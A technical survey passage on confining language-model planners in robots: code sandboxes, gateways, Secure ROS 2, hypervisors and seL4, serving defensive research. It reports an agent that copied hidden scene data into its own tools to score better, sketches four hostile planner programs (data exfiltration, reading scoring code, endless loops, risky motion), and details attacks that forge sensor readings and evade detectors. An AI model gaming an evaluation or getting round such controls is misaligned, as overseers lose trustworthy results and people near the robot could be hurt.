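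The same sandbox also ran with three real two-armed robots, which succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a papaya on a plate. Gao and colleagues did not report the sandbox's delay separately, but in one comparison on simulated tasks, a request to the model took about 16 seconds on average. Even starting a new virtual machine for every request, at 200 milliseconds each, would have added only about 1% to that time. A motor loop cannot tolerate that delay, so this kind of sandbox belongs around the planner's code.

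### TAMPAgent: a container behind a gateway

*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, confines a complete coding agent instead of a single Python process. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, writes scripts, saves files and calls services that find objects, plan grasps and move the robot. Most tests used a simulated RBY1, a wheeled robot with two arms, but the team also demonstrated the system on a real RBY1 and a real Unitree G1.

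The agent's Docker container has no Linux capabilities and cannot gain any. It can read the robot's documentation and write to a scratch folder, but it has no access to the Docker control socket, through which a program could start a container with more privileges. A firewall on the host blocks traffic to private network addresses and to every port on the host except the gateway's. A short-lived helper container installs the firewall rules, so the agent's container never has permission to change them.

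The gateway accepts 87 types of request, called routes, in simulation and 77 on the real robot, which has no functions for opening doors or drawers. It checks each request's method, path and contents before contacting the robot's software. It also replaces any credentials the agent supplies with a fixed identity, so a stolen password would not help the agent. The gateway never retries a request, which avoids moving the arm twice if a reply is lost. The list of routes and the agent's documentation come from the same registry, so they always match.

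When no evaluation is active on the real robot, the gateway blocks every call that changes anything, except the call that stops the robot. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for coding agents in general, with separate permissions for reading, editing inside a sandbox and full access.

After a request passes the gateway, the agent must still commit to a plan before the arm can move. Planning tools then certify that, for example, the arm can reach the cup and the path is free of collisions, and they sign the trajectory. The robot's software carries out a trajectory only if its signature is valid and there is a grant for the current step. The agent cannot write grants or invent sensor readings.

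In simulation, the software measures whether the hand is holding something. On the real robot, the agent judges this from the camera images and the planner has to rely on its report, so a mistaken or compromised agent could give the planner a false starting point.

The other gap is in the firewall, which leaves the public internet open so that the container can reach the model. Nothing in the setup as described prevents the agent's code from sending camera images of someone's kitchen to an outside server. Narasimha's design would close most of this gap by allowing connections only to the gateway, the name service and the model provider's address.

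### Four programs and the layers that stop them

Suppose that a planner, jailbroken or simply mistaken, produces one of these four programs. The function names follow HexaShell.

```python
# Network: contact an outside server
import socket
socket.create_connection(("203.0.113.7", 443))

# Source: read how the task is scored
open("/benchmark/task.py").read()

# Loop: never finish
while True: pass

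# Movement: press down with valid arguments
robot.goto("left", (-0.15, -0.17, 0.79),
           pitch=90, yaw=0, roll=0, contact=True)
```

| Program | *Code as Policies* | HexaShell | TAMPAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The text filter, unless the code disguises the import | Landlock for TCP, seccomp for other sockets | The firewall, but only for private addresses |
| Source | No layer | Landlock | The container, which does not hold the file |
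| Loop | No layer | The limit on processor time | The time budget for the whole attempt |
| Movement | No layer | No layer, if the arm can reach the position | No layer, if the planner certifies the movement |

In HexaShell, the import list would block the network program first. If the code obtained the socket library another way, Landlock would still block the connection. In TAMPAgent, the same program could not contact the robot or its cameras directly, but it could reach the public address used in this example, which the firewall allows.

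An endless loop is more dangerous when it moves the robot. A loop that swings the arm back and forth forever would use hardly any of HexaShell's processor-time limit, because time spent waiting for the robot doesn't count. A robot therefore needs a limit on movement as well as one on processor time. HexaShell has a separate movement budget, which on the real robots counts executed motion in units of 0.04 seconds.

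None of the sandboxes stops the movement program, because `goto` has to be on the list and the arguments are valid. A bad call can differ only slightly from a good one. In a simulated task from HexaShell's development records, an arm had to press buttons with its closed gripper. Pressing down to a height of about 0.80 metres worked in all eight scripted runs. When the arm pressed one centimetre lower, the button pried the gripper's fingers open and flung the arm in 6 of 10 runs in one round of development. Setting `contact=True` adds to the danger because the arm no longer stops early when it meets resistance, but inserting a plug would be difficult without this setting.

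Checks outside the sandbox can reject some bad movements. On HexaShell's real robots, a separate service plans every movement and refuses those that would cause a collision. TAMPAgent requires its certificates. These checks concern geometry, so a guardrail is needed to reject an action such as setting a cup down on a hot stove, which can be reachable, stable and free of collisions.

Mishra and colleagues rebuilt *Code as Policies* with the same model, container and gateway as TAMPAgent, but with fewer permitted routes. On five simulated tasks with obstacles, this version dropped an object or wrecked the scene in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 9 of 100 for TAMPAgent. None of these accidents required a breach of the sandbox. The planner's checks probably explain part of the improvement, although the two agents also planned differently.

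### Protection from attackers or fair experiments?

HexaShell's sandbox mainly keeps experiments fair. It hides the simulator, the task code and the layouts of the test scenes so that the agent can't look up the answers. When Gao and colleagues audited an earlier version of their agent, which wrote its own tools for each task, they found that it had copied object sizes from the scenes into the tools for seven tasks.

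TAMPAgent's sandbox protects the robot with a firewall, credentials and signed trajectories. For fairness, its gateway also removes the simulator's true object identities from replies and prevents the agent from declaring its own success.

Access to a simulator's internal data can greatly raise a score. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks with full access to the simulator's state and unlimited restarts, but only 30% of the same tasks with just the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, no restarts. The gap gives an idea of how far a leaky sandbox could inflate a result, though it does not measure cheating, since the rules allowed the extra access, and restarts helped more than exact knowledge of where objects were. In the stricter setting, the simulator and the grading program run in containers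 separate from the agent's.

Other developers also use isolation for both security and evaluation. *ETA* (2026), a system for robot agents, describes the separation between its agent and its robot services as "a security and evaluation boundary". *AgentBay* (2025) lists preventing cheating among the uses of sandboxes, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says that a controlled environment makes failures easier to reproduce and diagnose.

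A sandbox built for fairness uses many of the same tools as one built for security, but it only has to stop a model from taking shortcuts to a good score, whereas an attacker may know of an unpublished flaw in the Linux kernel. Gao and colleagues write that the simulator and the network stay out of reach "whatever a cell does" (a cell is one piece of generated code). That follows from the design if the kernel and the host process have no exploitable bugs, but the evaluations of HexaShell and TAMPAgent measured how well the robots completed tasks, not whether hostile code could break out.

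Testing would be a sensible next step. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes SandboxEval, a set of handcrafted tests that includes file manipulation and network calls. The paper also cites research that found that files from different sessions were not isolated from each other. On a household robot, this flaw could expose one family member's data to another.

### What a short list of calls costs the planner

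Some robot developers want fewer restrictions. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboHarness* that tools should be "a ladder, not a fence". Their agent can read and rewrite the code behind every tool, and it can command the joints directly, using 14 numbers for a pair of ARX X5 arms. They reason that each layer of abstraction makes some movements impossible. For example, an agent that can set only the gripper's position and angle may be unable to control where the elbow goes.

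The benefit is still uncertain. When they moved HexaShell's tools into their own system, the same model succeeded in 48% of 50 simulated kitchen tasks, up from 42%, a difference of three tasks. Success reached 62% when they lifted a limit on the number of turns. When they moved another system's tools, its score fell slightly, from 31.39 to 30.78.

If the agent can rewrite the `grasp` function, a force limit inside that function gives no protection. The limit has to be enforced below the joint commands, in software or hardware that the agent cannot edit, where a check can use only joint angles.

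Qu, Jiang and colleagues also inspected the published code of other robot agents and found a wide range of restrictions. HexaShell blocks joint commands. TinyAstral's agent cannot run code and can only call fixed tools. ASPIRE uses instructions in the prompt to control which files its agent may edit, but a jailbroken model could ignore them.

RoboHarness works with any coding agent, so a robot's protection may depend on which one its builder installs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that in July 2026 Claude Code had an operating-system sandbox that users had to turn on. Aider and OpenClaw had none and ran commands directly on the computer, so a robot builder who uses either one has to add a sandbox.

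## What keeps the robot's own programs apart?

A sandbox limits what the planner's code can reach. The camera driver, the navigation software and the node that sends wheel speeds usually run outside it and exchange messages over ROS 2. Unless the robot's builder turns on ROS 2's security features, any of these programs can send commands to any other.

### Discovery without a gatekeeper

ROS 2 normally sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard for moving data between programs. The original ROS needed a central master node to connect programs, but DDS does not. When a program starts, its DDS software announces it to the others in the same domain, a numbered group on the network, and links each publisher to the subscribers of its topic. This also works between machines. *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (Zhang, Keramat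 and colleagues, 2022) describes FogROS2, which uses automatic discovery over a virtual private network (VPN) to connect nodes in the cloud with nodes on the robot.

DDS has no central component that could reject unknown programs. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues explain in *SROS2* (2022) that, by default, DDS lets any program join any domain without authentication. Messages also travel unencrypted. On a household robot fetching a cup, a compromised music player could view the camera feed, cancel the drive to the kitchen or publish its own wheel speeds.

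The motor node would have trouble telling the difference, because ROS 2 messages don't identify their publisher, according to Deng, Xu and colleagues' *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022). In one of their simulations, a malicious robot overrode another robot's position reports by sending false ones more often.

### From certificates to encrypted topics

Secure ROS 2 is a set of features and tools for switching on the security functions of DDS. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, explains that it uses three of them: authentication, access control and cryptography. They work together as follows:

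1. The robot's owner creates a certificate authority, which consists of a private key for signing files and a public certificate for checking the signatures.
2. A tool gives each program, or group of programs, its own private key and a certificate signed by the authority. The certificate ties the key to a name such as `/planner`.
3. The owner lists the topics, services and actions that each name may use. The authority signs this permissions file and a governance file, which holds rules for the whole domain, such as whether to refuse programs without a certificate.
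4. When two programs meet, each answers a random challenge to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. They also agree on secret keys for their messages.
5. Each program checks the other's signed permissions. Messages then travel under AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also reveals tampering.

The receiving program also checks permissions, so a hijacked planner can't gain access to the motors by disabling the check in its own process.

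The files for one name form a "security enclave", which is a set of credentials in an ordinary folder. Unlike the Intel TEEs that are also called enclaves, it has no hardware protection. White and Arguedas (2020) point out in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* that nodes sharing a process normally share one identity as well as memory, so code in one node can use permissions meant for another. A planner therefore needs its own process.

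All of this is off by default, even when the files are in place, according to *ROS 2 Security* in the ROS 2 documentation. Once the builder turns it on, a node with missing or faulty files still starts, but without protection, unless the builder also selects a strict mode called "Enforce". Protected nodes do not communicate with unprotected ones, so a mistake in one node's files usually shows up as a broken connection. But if the builder mistypes the path to the folder that holds all the credentials, every node could start unprotected and the robot would appear to work normally.

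The authority's private key needs the most care, since anyone who has it can add programs and rewrite permissions. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore* suggests that owners can store it offline. The machine that creates the keys also needs protection. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that the malicious SROS2 package from 2025 could steal credentials as they were created and hide them in requests for internet addresses. Creating the keys on a computer with no network connection would have blocked that route.

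### A policy for the planner

The policy below lets the planner request a drive or a grasp and receive camera images, but not set wheel speeds. It uses the format from *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019), with names chosen for the cup errand.

```xml
<policy version="0.2.0">
  <enclaves>
    <enclave path="/planner">
      <profiles>
        <profile ns="/" node="planner">
          <actions call="ALLOW">
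            <action>navigate_to_pose</action>
            <action>grasp</action>
          </actions>
          <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
            <topic>camera/image</topic>
          </topics>
          <topics publish="DENY">
            <topic>cmd_vel</topic>
          </topics>
        </profile>
      </profiles>
    </enclave>
  </enclaves>
</policy>
```

The topic `cmd_vel` carries wheel speeds on many ROS robots. Secure ROS 2 already blocks everything the policy doesn't allow, but the rule denying `cmd_vel` is still useful because a denial overrides any permission in the same enclave, including one that a wildcard grants by accident. White and Fazzari discourage wildcards, partly because a pattern meant for topics may also match actions. A working policy would need a few more entries for the logging and settings that ROS 2 nodes use.

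A tool translates the policy into DDS permissions, and the authority signs the result. In the ROS 2 documentation's *Setting access controls*, a demonstration node with permission to publish on one topic fails to start in strict mode when someone configures it to publish on another. Adding a single space to the signed file also stops the node from starting.

Secure ROS 2 can generate a draft access policy from the activity of a running robot. The draft needs careful review because it will include any access that a node used unnecessarily and may leave out access that the robot needs only in an emergency.

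The policy controls which channels the planner can use, by name, but not the contents of its messages, so it allows "grasp the knife" as well as "grasp the cup".

The other gap is that an enclave's private key is a file. If the planner and the wheel-speed node run under the same Linux account, code from the planner may be able to read the wheel-speed node's key and start a program under that node's name. A container or Landlock rule that hides the key folder from the planner prevents this. *SROS* (White, 2016) presented an early design for the original ROS that combined topic permissions with a kernel-enforced profile limiting which resources each node's process could use. Builders who use Secure ROS 2 have to add the kernel-enforced profile themselves.

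### What encryption costs

Encryption adds delay, though how much depends on the message and the software. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that Secure ROS 2 almost doubled the delay in some tests on a wired network and could significantly reduce throughput. A VPN was faster in most cases, but it only protects the connection between machines. It has no permissions for individual topics, so it can't separate two programs on the same robot.

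The 2018 figures come from early versions of ROS 2. Four years later, Deng and colleagues tested wheeled TurtleBot3 robots. Navigation used 42.5% of the processor and exploration used 45.2%, and turning on Secure ROS 2 did not significantly raise either figure.

Encryption and integrity checks affect small messages most, because they add a fixed overhead to each message. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured this on medical monitoring equipment, which uses DDS but isn't a robot. On a secured wired link, delay rose notably for 32-byte messages. Throughput for small messages also fell when the system sent each one separately instead of in batches. A standard ROS 2 wheel-speed command contains 48 bytes of data, so its relative overhead is probably high. The overhead matters less for the goals that the planner occasionally sends.

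In the forum post *Expose secure communication only with specified entities*, Tomoya preferred to leave traffic within the robot unauthenticated and unencrypted for performance, and to protect only the nodes that outsiders can reach. This would stop a stranger on the Wi-Fi, but a hijacked planner on the robot could still publish wheel speeds. A compromise is to keep authentication and permissions and drop only encryption, since the governance file has separate settings for them.

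### Permissions that outlived their withdrawal

In 2022, Deng and colleagues published the first systematic study of Secure ROS 2's security. They reduced the communication code to 23 key functions, built a formal model of how these interact, and had a program search the model for violations of six security requirements. It found four flaws, present in all three ROS 2 versions they examined:

- **Old permission files stayed valid.** When the owner replaced a file, the authority's signature on the old one still passed the check. A malicious robot could keep a copy and go on using it.
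- **Nodes read new permissions only when they restarted.** A node that refused to restart kept its old access.
- **The default settings signed the outer layer of messages but did not encrypt it.** An eavesdropper could work out which nodes and topics existed and who was talking to whom.
- **Permission files in official example projects contained too much.** A robot could read other nodes' permissions in its own file.

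The attacker in this study is a member of a robot team with valid credentials. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to doors in areas it had finished and closed them, which blocked the other robots. The researchers also tested three real TurtleBot3 robots, none with a language model, in a warehouse setting. False position messages made one robot drive into walls and other robots. When the researchers turned on its local obstacle avoidance, it stopped instead, because the commands from the control station contradicted what its sensors detected.

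The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the flaws and published instructions for revoking certificates by hand. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, notes that since the Humble release an enclave can include a revocation list, which names certificates programs should no longer accept. This addresses the old permission files if the owner keeps the list up to date on every robot. Deng and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully fix the first two flaws in a team of robots, because the owner can't constantly monitor machines on an unreliable network. The problem is smaller on a single household robot, because the operating system can restart the planner's process with new permissions.

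They also built their own defence, which encrypts each message separately for its permitted recipients. In their tests, it blocked the first three flaws but added about 4 milliseconds per message, too much for a fast motor loop. Processor use during navigation rose from 42.5% to 62.9%. They suspected this was partly because they wrote the defence in Python.

### Signed and false

The 2022 flaws concerned who could use a channel. *Seeing is Not Believing*, published by Shen, Geng and colleagues in September 2026, describes an attack that works even when all of Secure ROS 2's protections work as intended.

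The attacker starts with code in a third-party ROS 2 package or container that the victim has installed. This code has only an ordinary user's rights and doesn't need stolen keys or any change to ROS 2's own files. It runs in the same environment as the robot's application and alters messages after the application produces them but before Secure ROS 2 signs and encrypts them.

The researchers tested the attack on a real Franka Emika arm running ROS 2 Humble. Normally, a policy model turns a command such as "pick and place" into control signals. In the attack, a person steered the real arm by keyboard while a simulated arm carried out the expected task. The simulated arm's readings replaced the real ones, so the operator's display showed a normal run. The hijack succeeded in all 100 trials with Secure ROS 2 off and in all 100 with it on.

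Secure ROS 2 made no difference because a signature on a message, like one on a LoRA adapter, shows only where it came from and that nobody has changed it since. The signing software cannot check a reading such as "joint 2 at 40 degrees" against the arm's actual position. If other code changes the reading before it is signed, Secure ROS 2 will sign and deliver the false version.

The policy model also received the false readings, and a language-model planner in its place would have received them too. Encryption stops reports from being forged on the network, but it does not stop this forgery, which happens inside the robot.

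Shen and colleagues then checked whether software could recognise the forged joint data, replaying the attack 100 times against each of four detectors.

| Detector | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|
| Limits on position, speed and effort | 98% |
| Agreement between speed and change in position | 100% |
| Typical patterns of shaking across joints | 95% |
| A small AI model trained on genuine readings | 87% |

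Even if no two detectors caught the same forgery, all four together would miss 80%. The last three did much better against crude fakes made from the simulator's raw output, with each letting through between 5% and 13%. Statistical checks may therefore catch a careless attacker, but they are weak protection against one who has studied the robot.

The timing also did little to reveal the attack. No messages were lost, and they took less than 3 milliseconds to reach the DDS software, compared with 33 milliseconds between joint readings. Camera images were harder to fake. The team forged only a still picture of the finished task, and considered it impractical for the attacker to fake convincing live video from several cameras.

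Part of this weakness was already known. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) replaced the cryptography library beneath DDS with an altered copy that recorded keys and other secrets. They noted that DDS Security assumes a secure operating system and doesn't keep checking the software it depends on. The 2026 attack is harder to spot because the official ROS 2 files still pass a check.

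### Where the malicious code could come from

Robot builders often download a container image with ROS 2 and the drivers for their hardware already installed. Shen and colleagues collected data on 4,429 ROS-related images on Docker's public registry. Images from well-known verified publishers accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads. The other 7.6 million downloads were of about 4,400 images from all other publishers.

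They did not report finding any malicious images. According to the figures, most builders choose an established publisher, but an attacker could hide a malicious image among thousands that few people have examined. Container isolation doesn't help in this case, because the malicious code and the robot's application would be inside the same container.

The team reported the attack to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it and discussed it at a project management meeting. The paper does not mention a patch. It proposes that a secure microcontroller or TEE sign each reading at the sensor and include a counter, so that an attacker cannot forge a reading or reuse an old one. The researchers did not build this defence. The table compares it with four more familiar measures, which they also did not test against the attack.

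| Change | How it would have narrowed the attack | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate Linux account for each node | Malicious code in a minor tool could not interfere with the arm's node | A malicious package that the arm's node itself loads |
| Read-only images from a known publisher | Code that arrives later could not install itself in the image | An image that was malicious from the start |
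| Verified start-up | A node would not start with unapproved code or settings | Flaws in approved software |
| An independent sensor on another computer | The operator could see the arm's real movements | The hijack, until someone stops the arm |
| Signatures made at the sensor | False readings would lack a valid signature | Altered commands to the motors |

Verified start-up would work only if it checked everything the node loads, since the attack leaves the official files untouched. The checking program also has to run with more privileges than the node, or the malicious code could switch it off.

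For a robot at home, the independent sensor may be the easiest to add. A cheap camera in the kitchen, with its own computer and no ROS 2 software from the same supplier, would show whether the arm was holding a cup or a knife. To prevent injury, it would also need a way to cut the arm's power without going through the compromised computer.

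## What do hypervisors and verified kernels add?

A camera with its own computer keeps working when an intruder takes over the robot's main computer. Hypervisors and microkernels are designed to provide similar separation on a single chip.

Containers, Landlock rules and user accounts all depend on the same Linux kernel, which keeps the records of what each process may do. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can rewrite those records and defeat every container and account on the robot at once.

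According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, software typically has one to three bugs per thousand lines, and Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. A robot loads only part of this code, but even a tenth of it would probably contain thousands of bugs.

A hypervisor runs in a processor mode with more privileges than the Linux kernel, so root access in a Linux guest gives no control over the rest of the chip. A hypervisor can also be thousands of times smaller than Linux, which leaves far fewer flaws for an attacker to find. Microkernels stay small by running drivers and file systems as ordinary, isolated processes. One microkernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code and can host Linux as a guest.

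### Dividing the chip with Jailhouse

Jailhouse is an open-source hypervisor from Siemens that divides a computer into fixed partitions, which it calls cells. Ramsauer, Kiszka and colleagues (2017), in *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)*, describe an unusual start-up. Linux boots first and sets up the hardware, then loads Jailhouse, which takes control and turns the running Linux into a guest. To create a second cell, Linux gives up some of its cores, memory and devices. Four mechanisms keep the cells apart:

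- **Fixed cores.** Each core belongs to one cell, so a planner stuck in an endless loop can use up only its own cores.
- **Second-stage page tables.** Linux translates each program's memory addresses into what it takes to be physical addresses. The processor then translates these again, using a table that only Jailhouse can change. If an address lies outside the cell's share, the access fails and Jailhouse stops the cell.
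- **Control over device memory access.** Cameras and network cards can write to memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. A system memory management unit (SMMU) applies similar tables to devices. Without one, an intruder in Linux could tell the network card to overwrite the motor controller.
- **Interrupt assignment.** An interrupt is a signal from a device that needs attention. Jailhouse delivers it only to the cell that owns the device.

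Cells communicate by writing to a block of shared memory and signalling the other side to read it. Jailhouse doesn't check what they write, so the motor software has to treat every message from Linux as untrusted.

Ramsauer and colleagues built a drone controller this way on an NVIDIA Jetson TK1. Two cores ran the flight software, leaving two for jobs such as Wi-Fi and camera tracking. In a separate test on the same board, Jailhouse raised the average response time to an interrupt from 0.45 to about 1.3 microseconds. The slowest response, with the other cells under heavy load, took 5.56 microseconds, about half a percent of a one-millisecond motor-control cycle.

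The Jailhouse hypervisor is small. Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, counted 9,929 lines of code in it and 2,180 in its Linux driver. But they argue that the original Linux cell belongs in the trusted computing base of every other cell, because it loads their software and helps manage them. An intruder who gains root in Linux before the motor cell starts could load altered software into that cell.

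### Jiao: a robot arm's computer in three parts

*Jiao*, the May 2026 study of an industrial robot arm, uses Jailhouse to create three partitions. One runs Linux, ROS 2 and the user's applications, and another runs motor control, with its own connection to the motors. The third, the Safe IO Cell, controls the electrical lines that enable the motors, apply the brakes and trigger the emergency stop. It checks that "heartbeat" signals arrive regularly and that commands stay within preset limits, and it can stop the arm even if the motor software has frozen. An operator has to approve the restart.

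Yen and colleagues also wanted robot owners to be able to change settings such as force limits without understanding hypervisors. An application requests the change through an ordinary ROS-style interface. A service checks the new value against declared bounds and sends it through shared memory with a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp. The motor partition either applies the whole update or rejects it and keeps the last good values.

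The checksum catches accidental corruption. It uses no secret key, so an intruder in the Linux partition could calculate a valid checksum for a harmful value, and only the limits enforced outside Linux would remain as a defence.

To measure timing, the team recorded ten minutes of traffic from the 1,000 Hz control loop while perception and other software ran on the same chip, then replayed the workload with the partitions in place.

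| Timing of the control loop | Shared system | Partitioned system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of cycle length | 12.58 microseconds | 1.95 microseconds |
| Error that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 microseconds | 7.8 microseconds |
| Largest error | 321.5 microseconds | 32.8 microseconds |
| Cycles more than 50 microseconds off | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

The partitions made the loop much steadier, which matters when several joints have to move together. But the shared system didn't miss a cycle either, so the test doesn't show that isolation prevented a failure. The other software also ran normally. Yen and colleagues didn't attack the system, and they left deliberate fault injection for future work.

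### HACMS: attackers inside a flying helicopter

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, ran a much harsher test. It used two aircraft without language models: a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a "red team" of professional penetration testers received all the source code and design documents but had to attack remotely. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

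The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that they broke into the helicopter in less than an hour through configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, but the red team went on to reach its flight-control computer.

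The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter first, rewriting its flight control and radio software in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out memory errors. This produced about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The red team spent another six weeks attacking this version and failed to break in. The quadcopter did not yet use seL4, so better code alone had stopped the remote attacks.

In the next phase, both aircraft had two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and directed the route. seL4 ran on the mission computer and divided it into partitions. One contained the security-critical software, including all the code for communicating with the ground. Another contained Linux and unverified camera software, to represent the old code that real projects have to keep. The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks,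 a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

The researchers then gave the red team root access to the Linux partition for six weeks. The attackers could run any code there and wreck the camera software, but they couldn't leave the partition or disrupt the aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. The camera application failed completely, but the flight continued normally. DARPA repeated the experiment on the helicopter with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

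Later flights tested attacks through two other entry points, and both failed against the final version. One attack used an infected maintenance device in the helicopter's USB socket to try to spread malware from the data logger to other software on the mission computer. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the route and take the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace.

The camera test is the closest match to a hijacked planner, because the attacker started with full control of one Linux guest. But a planner must be able to request movement, which a camera program doesn't need to do. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. If a robot treats its planner as an authorised user, the same design would carry out even the planner's most harmful commands.

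### What the seL4 proof covers

Six weeks without a break-in can't rule out a flaw that the red team missed. That is the purpose of the mathematical proofs, which a computer checks step by step. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists the main results:

- **Functional correctness.** The kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else.
- **Binary correctness.** The machine code matches the C code, so a compiler error can't undo the first result.
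- **Security.** The kernel enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability between programs. Availability here means only that one program can't interfere with another's access to resources, not that a task meets its deadline.

Some versions of seL4 have only some of these proofs. Fisher and colleagues say the original effort took 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional errors in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, although people have found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs leave out.

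The HACMS team also proved that the quadcopter's own software was free of memory errors, dropped any message that was malformed or lacked authentication, and eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The last property included no deadline for acting on a message, and an attacker could still jam the radio to stop messages from arriving.

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* and seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* set out the conditions. The table adds what each would mean for a robot.

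| Condition or limit | Consequence for a robot |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as documented | A faulty or physically altered chip can break the isolation |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Confidence in this code rests on human review and testing |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Camera and network drivers need verification or an SMMU, and no verified configuration covers the SMMU |
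| The builder sets the permissions correctly | seL4 will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one |
| The confidentiality proof excludes timing | One partition may learn something from how long another takes |

Heiser adds that the proofs cover only one processor core, while most robot computers have several. Work is in progress on a proof for a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

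Timing is another weak point, because a motor task needs a guaranteed share of the processor. A newer version of seL4 can enforce that share. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that engineers completed this version's functional correctness proof for RISC-V processors in 2026 but still have to transfer it to 64-bit Arm, which current Jetson boards use. The standard version gained its full set of security proofs on 64-bit Arm the same year. A later release, 17.0.0, fixed flaws, some of them reported by Anthropic, in the parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover.

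### Moving existing autonomy software onto seL4

A robot builder is unlikely to rewrite a planner in Ivory. In September 2025, the aerospace company Collins tested an alternative that left the software unchanged. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes the software, RapidEdge, which takes a mission goal from an operator, plans the actions of several drones and steers them. RapidEdge resembles a language-model planner more closely than the HACMS camera software does, although Cofer does not mention a language model.

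The team ran RapidEdge inside a Linux virtual machine on seL4, with a single interface to the outside. It completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight, but this time the aircraft and sensors were simulated and the only real hardware was one development board. RapidEdge normally needs several cores, and seL4's multicore support was unfinished, so two RapidEdge applications ran on the simulation computers instead. Cofer reports no attack on the system, so the result shows that existing software can still work when moved onto seL4, while the argument for security rests on the kernel's proofs.

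Work on ground robots is at a similar stage. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a planned demonstration on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that police and soldiers can throw into a building. Another project, for US Army vehicles, has proofs of concept for running ROS 2 either inside a reduced Linux guest or directly on seL4. The second option removes Linux from beneath the robot's programs, but developers have to adapt the software they want to keep.

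### Caches and memory bandwidth

Partitions on one chip still share the bus that connects them to memory, and usually a cache, which is a small, fast store for recently used data. A busy program in one partition can push another partition's data out of the cache and fill the bus with its own requests. Page tables don't prevent this, because the program never reads or changes the other partition's memory.

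Martins and Pinto measured the slowdown on a four-core Arm board without a robot. When nothing else was running, Jailhouse slowed a set of industrial and automotive benchmarks by less than 1%, and seL4 slowed them by up to 7%. When a neighbouring workload continuously wrote to a block of memory the size of the shared cache, the benchmarks took about 105% longer on Jailhouse and 125% longer on seL4 in the worst cases.

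Cache colouring reduces this interference. Each page of memory can occupy only certain parts of the cache, so a hypervisor can give different partitions pages that use different parts. Colouring alone slowed the benchmarks by up to 20%, partly because each partition had less cache. With the noisy neighbour running, the slowdown reached about 60%, since the partitions still competed for the memory bus.

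The test program also responded to interrupts more slowly. It took about 0.2 microseconds without a hypervisor, but with the noisy neighbour it took 7.7 microseconds on Jailhouse and 85.9 on seL4, the latter nearly 9% of a one-millisecond motor cycle. Much of seL4's delay came from the software that manages its virtual machines, because each interrupt required four entries into the kernel. A motor controller written to run directly on seL4 should avoid that part of the delay.

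A hijacked planner could cause this kind of interference on purpose. Martins and Pinto recommend memory throttling, which pauses a core when it has used up its allowance of memory traffic. A monitor like Jiao's Safe IO Cell instead stops the arm if the motor software falls too far behind. That prevents an uncontrolled movement, but it also lets the attacker halt the robot at will.

### Why the graphics processor is harder to partition

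A camera driver is comparatively easy to confine because it controls one device, uses a known set of memory buffers and produces a steady stream of images. Heiser describes how LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine and use an SMMU to restrict the device. Other partitions receive only the data, which for uncompressed full-HD colour video at 30 frames a second comes to about 0.19 gigabytes a second.

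A planner running on the robot moves far more data than the camera. A typical language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, reads about 8 gigabytes from memory for every word or word fragment it produces. At ten fragments a second, that is about 80 gigabytes a second, more than 400 times the camera's traffic. On a Jetson, the graphics processor reads this data from the same memory that the motor controller uses. Throttling the CPU cores doesn't limit the graphics processor's traffic, and none of the four hypervisors that Martins and Pinto tested manages memory traffic from devices.

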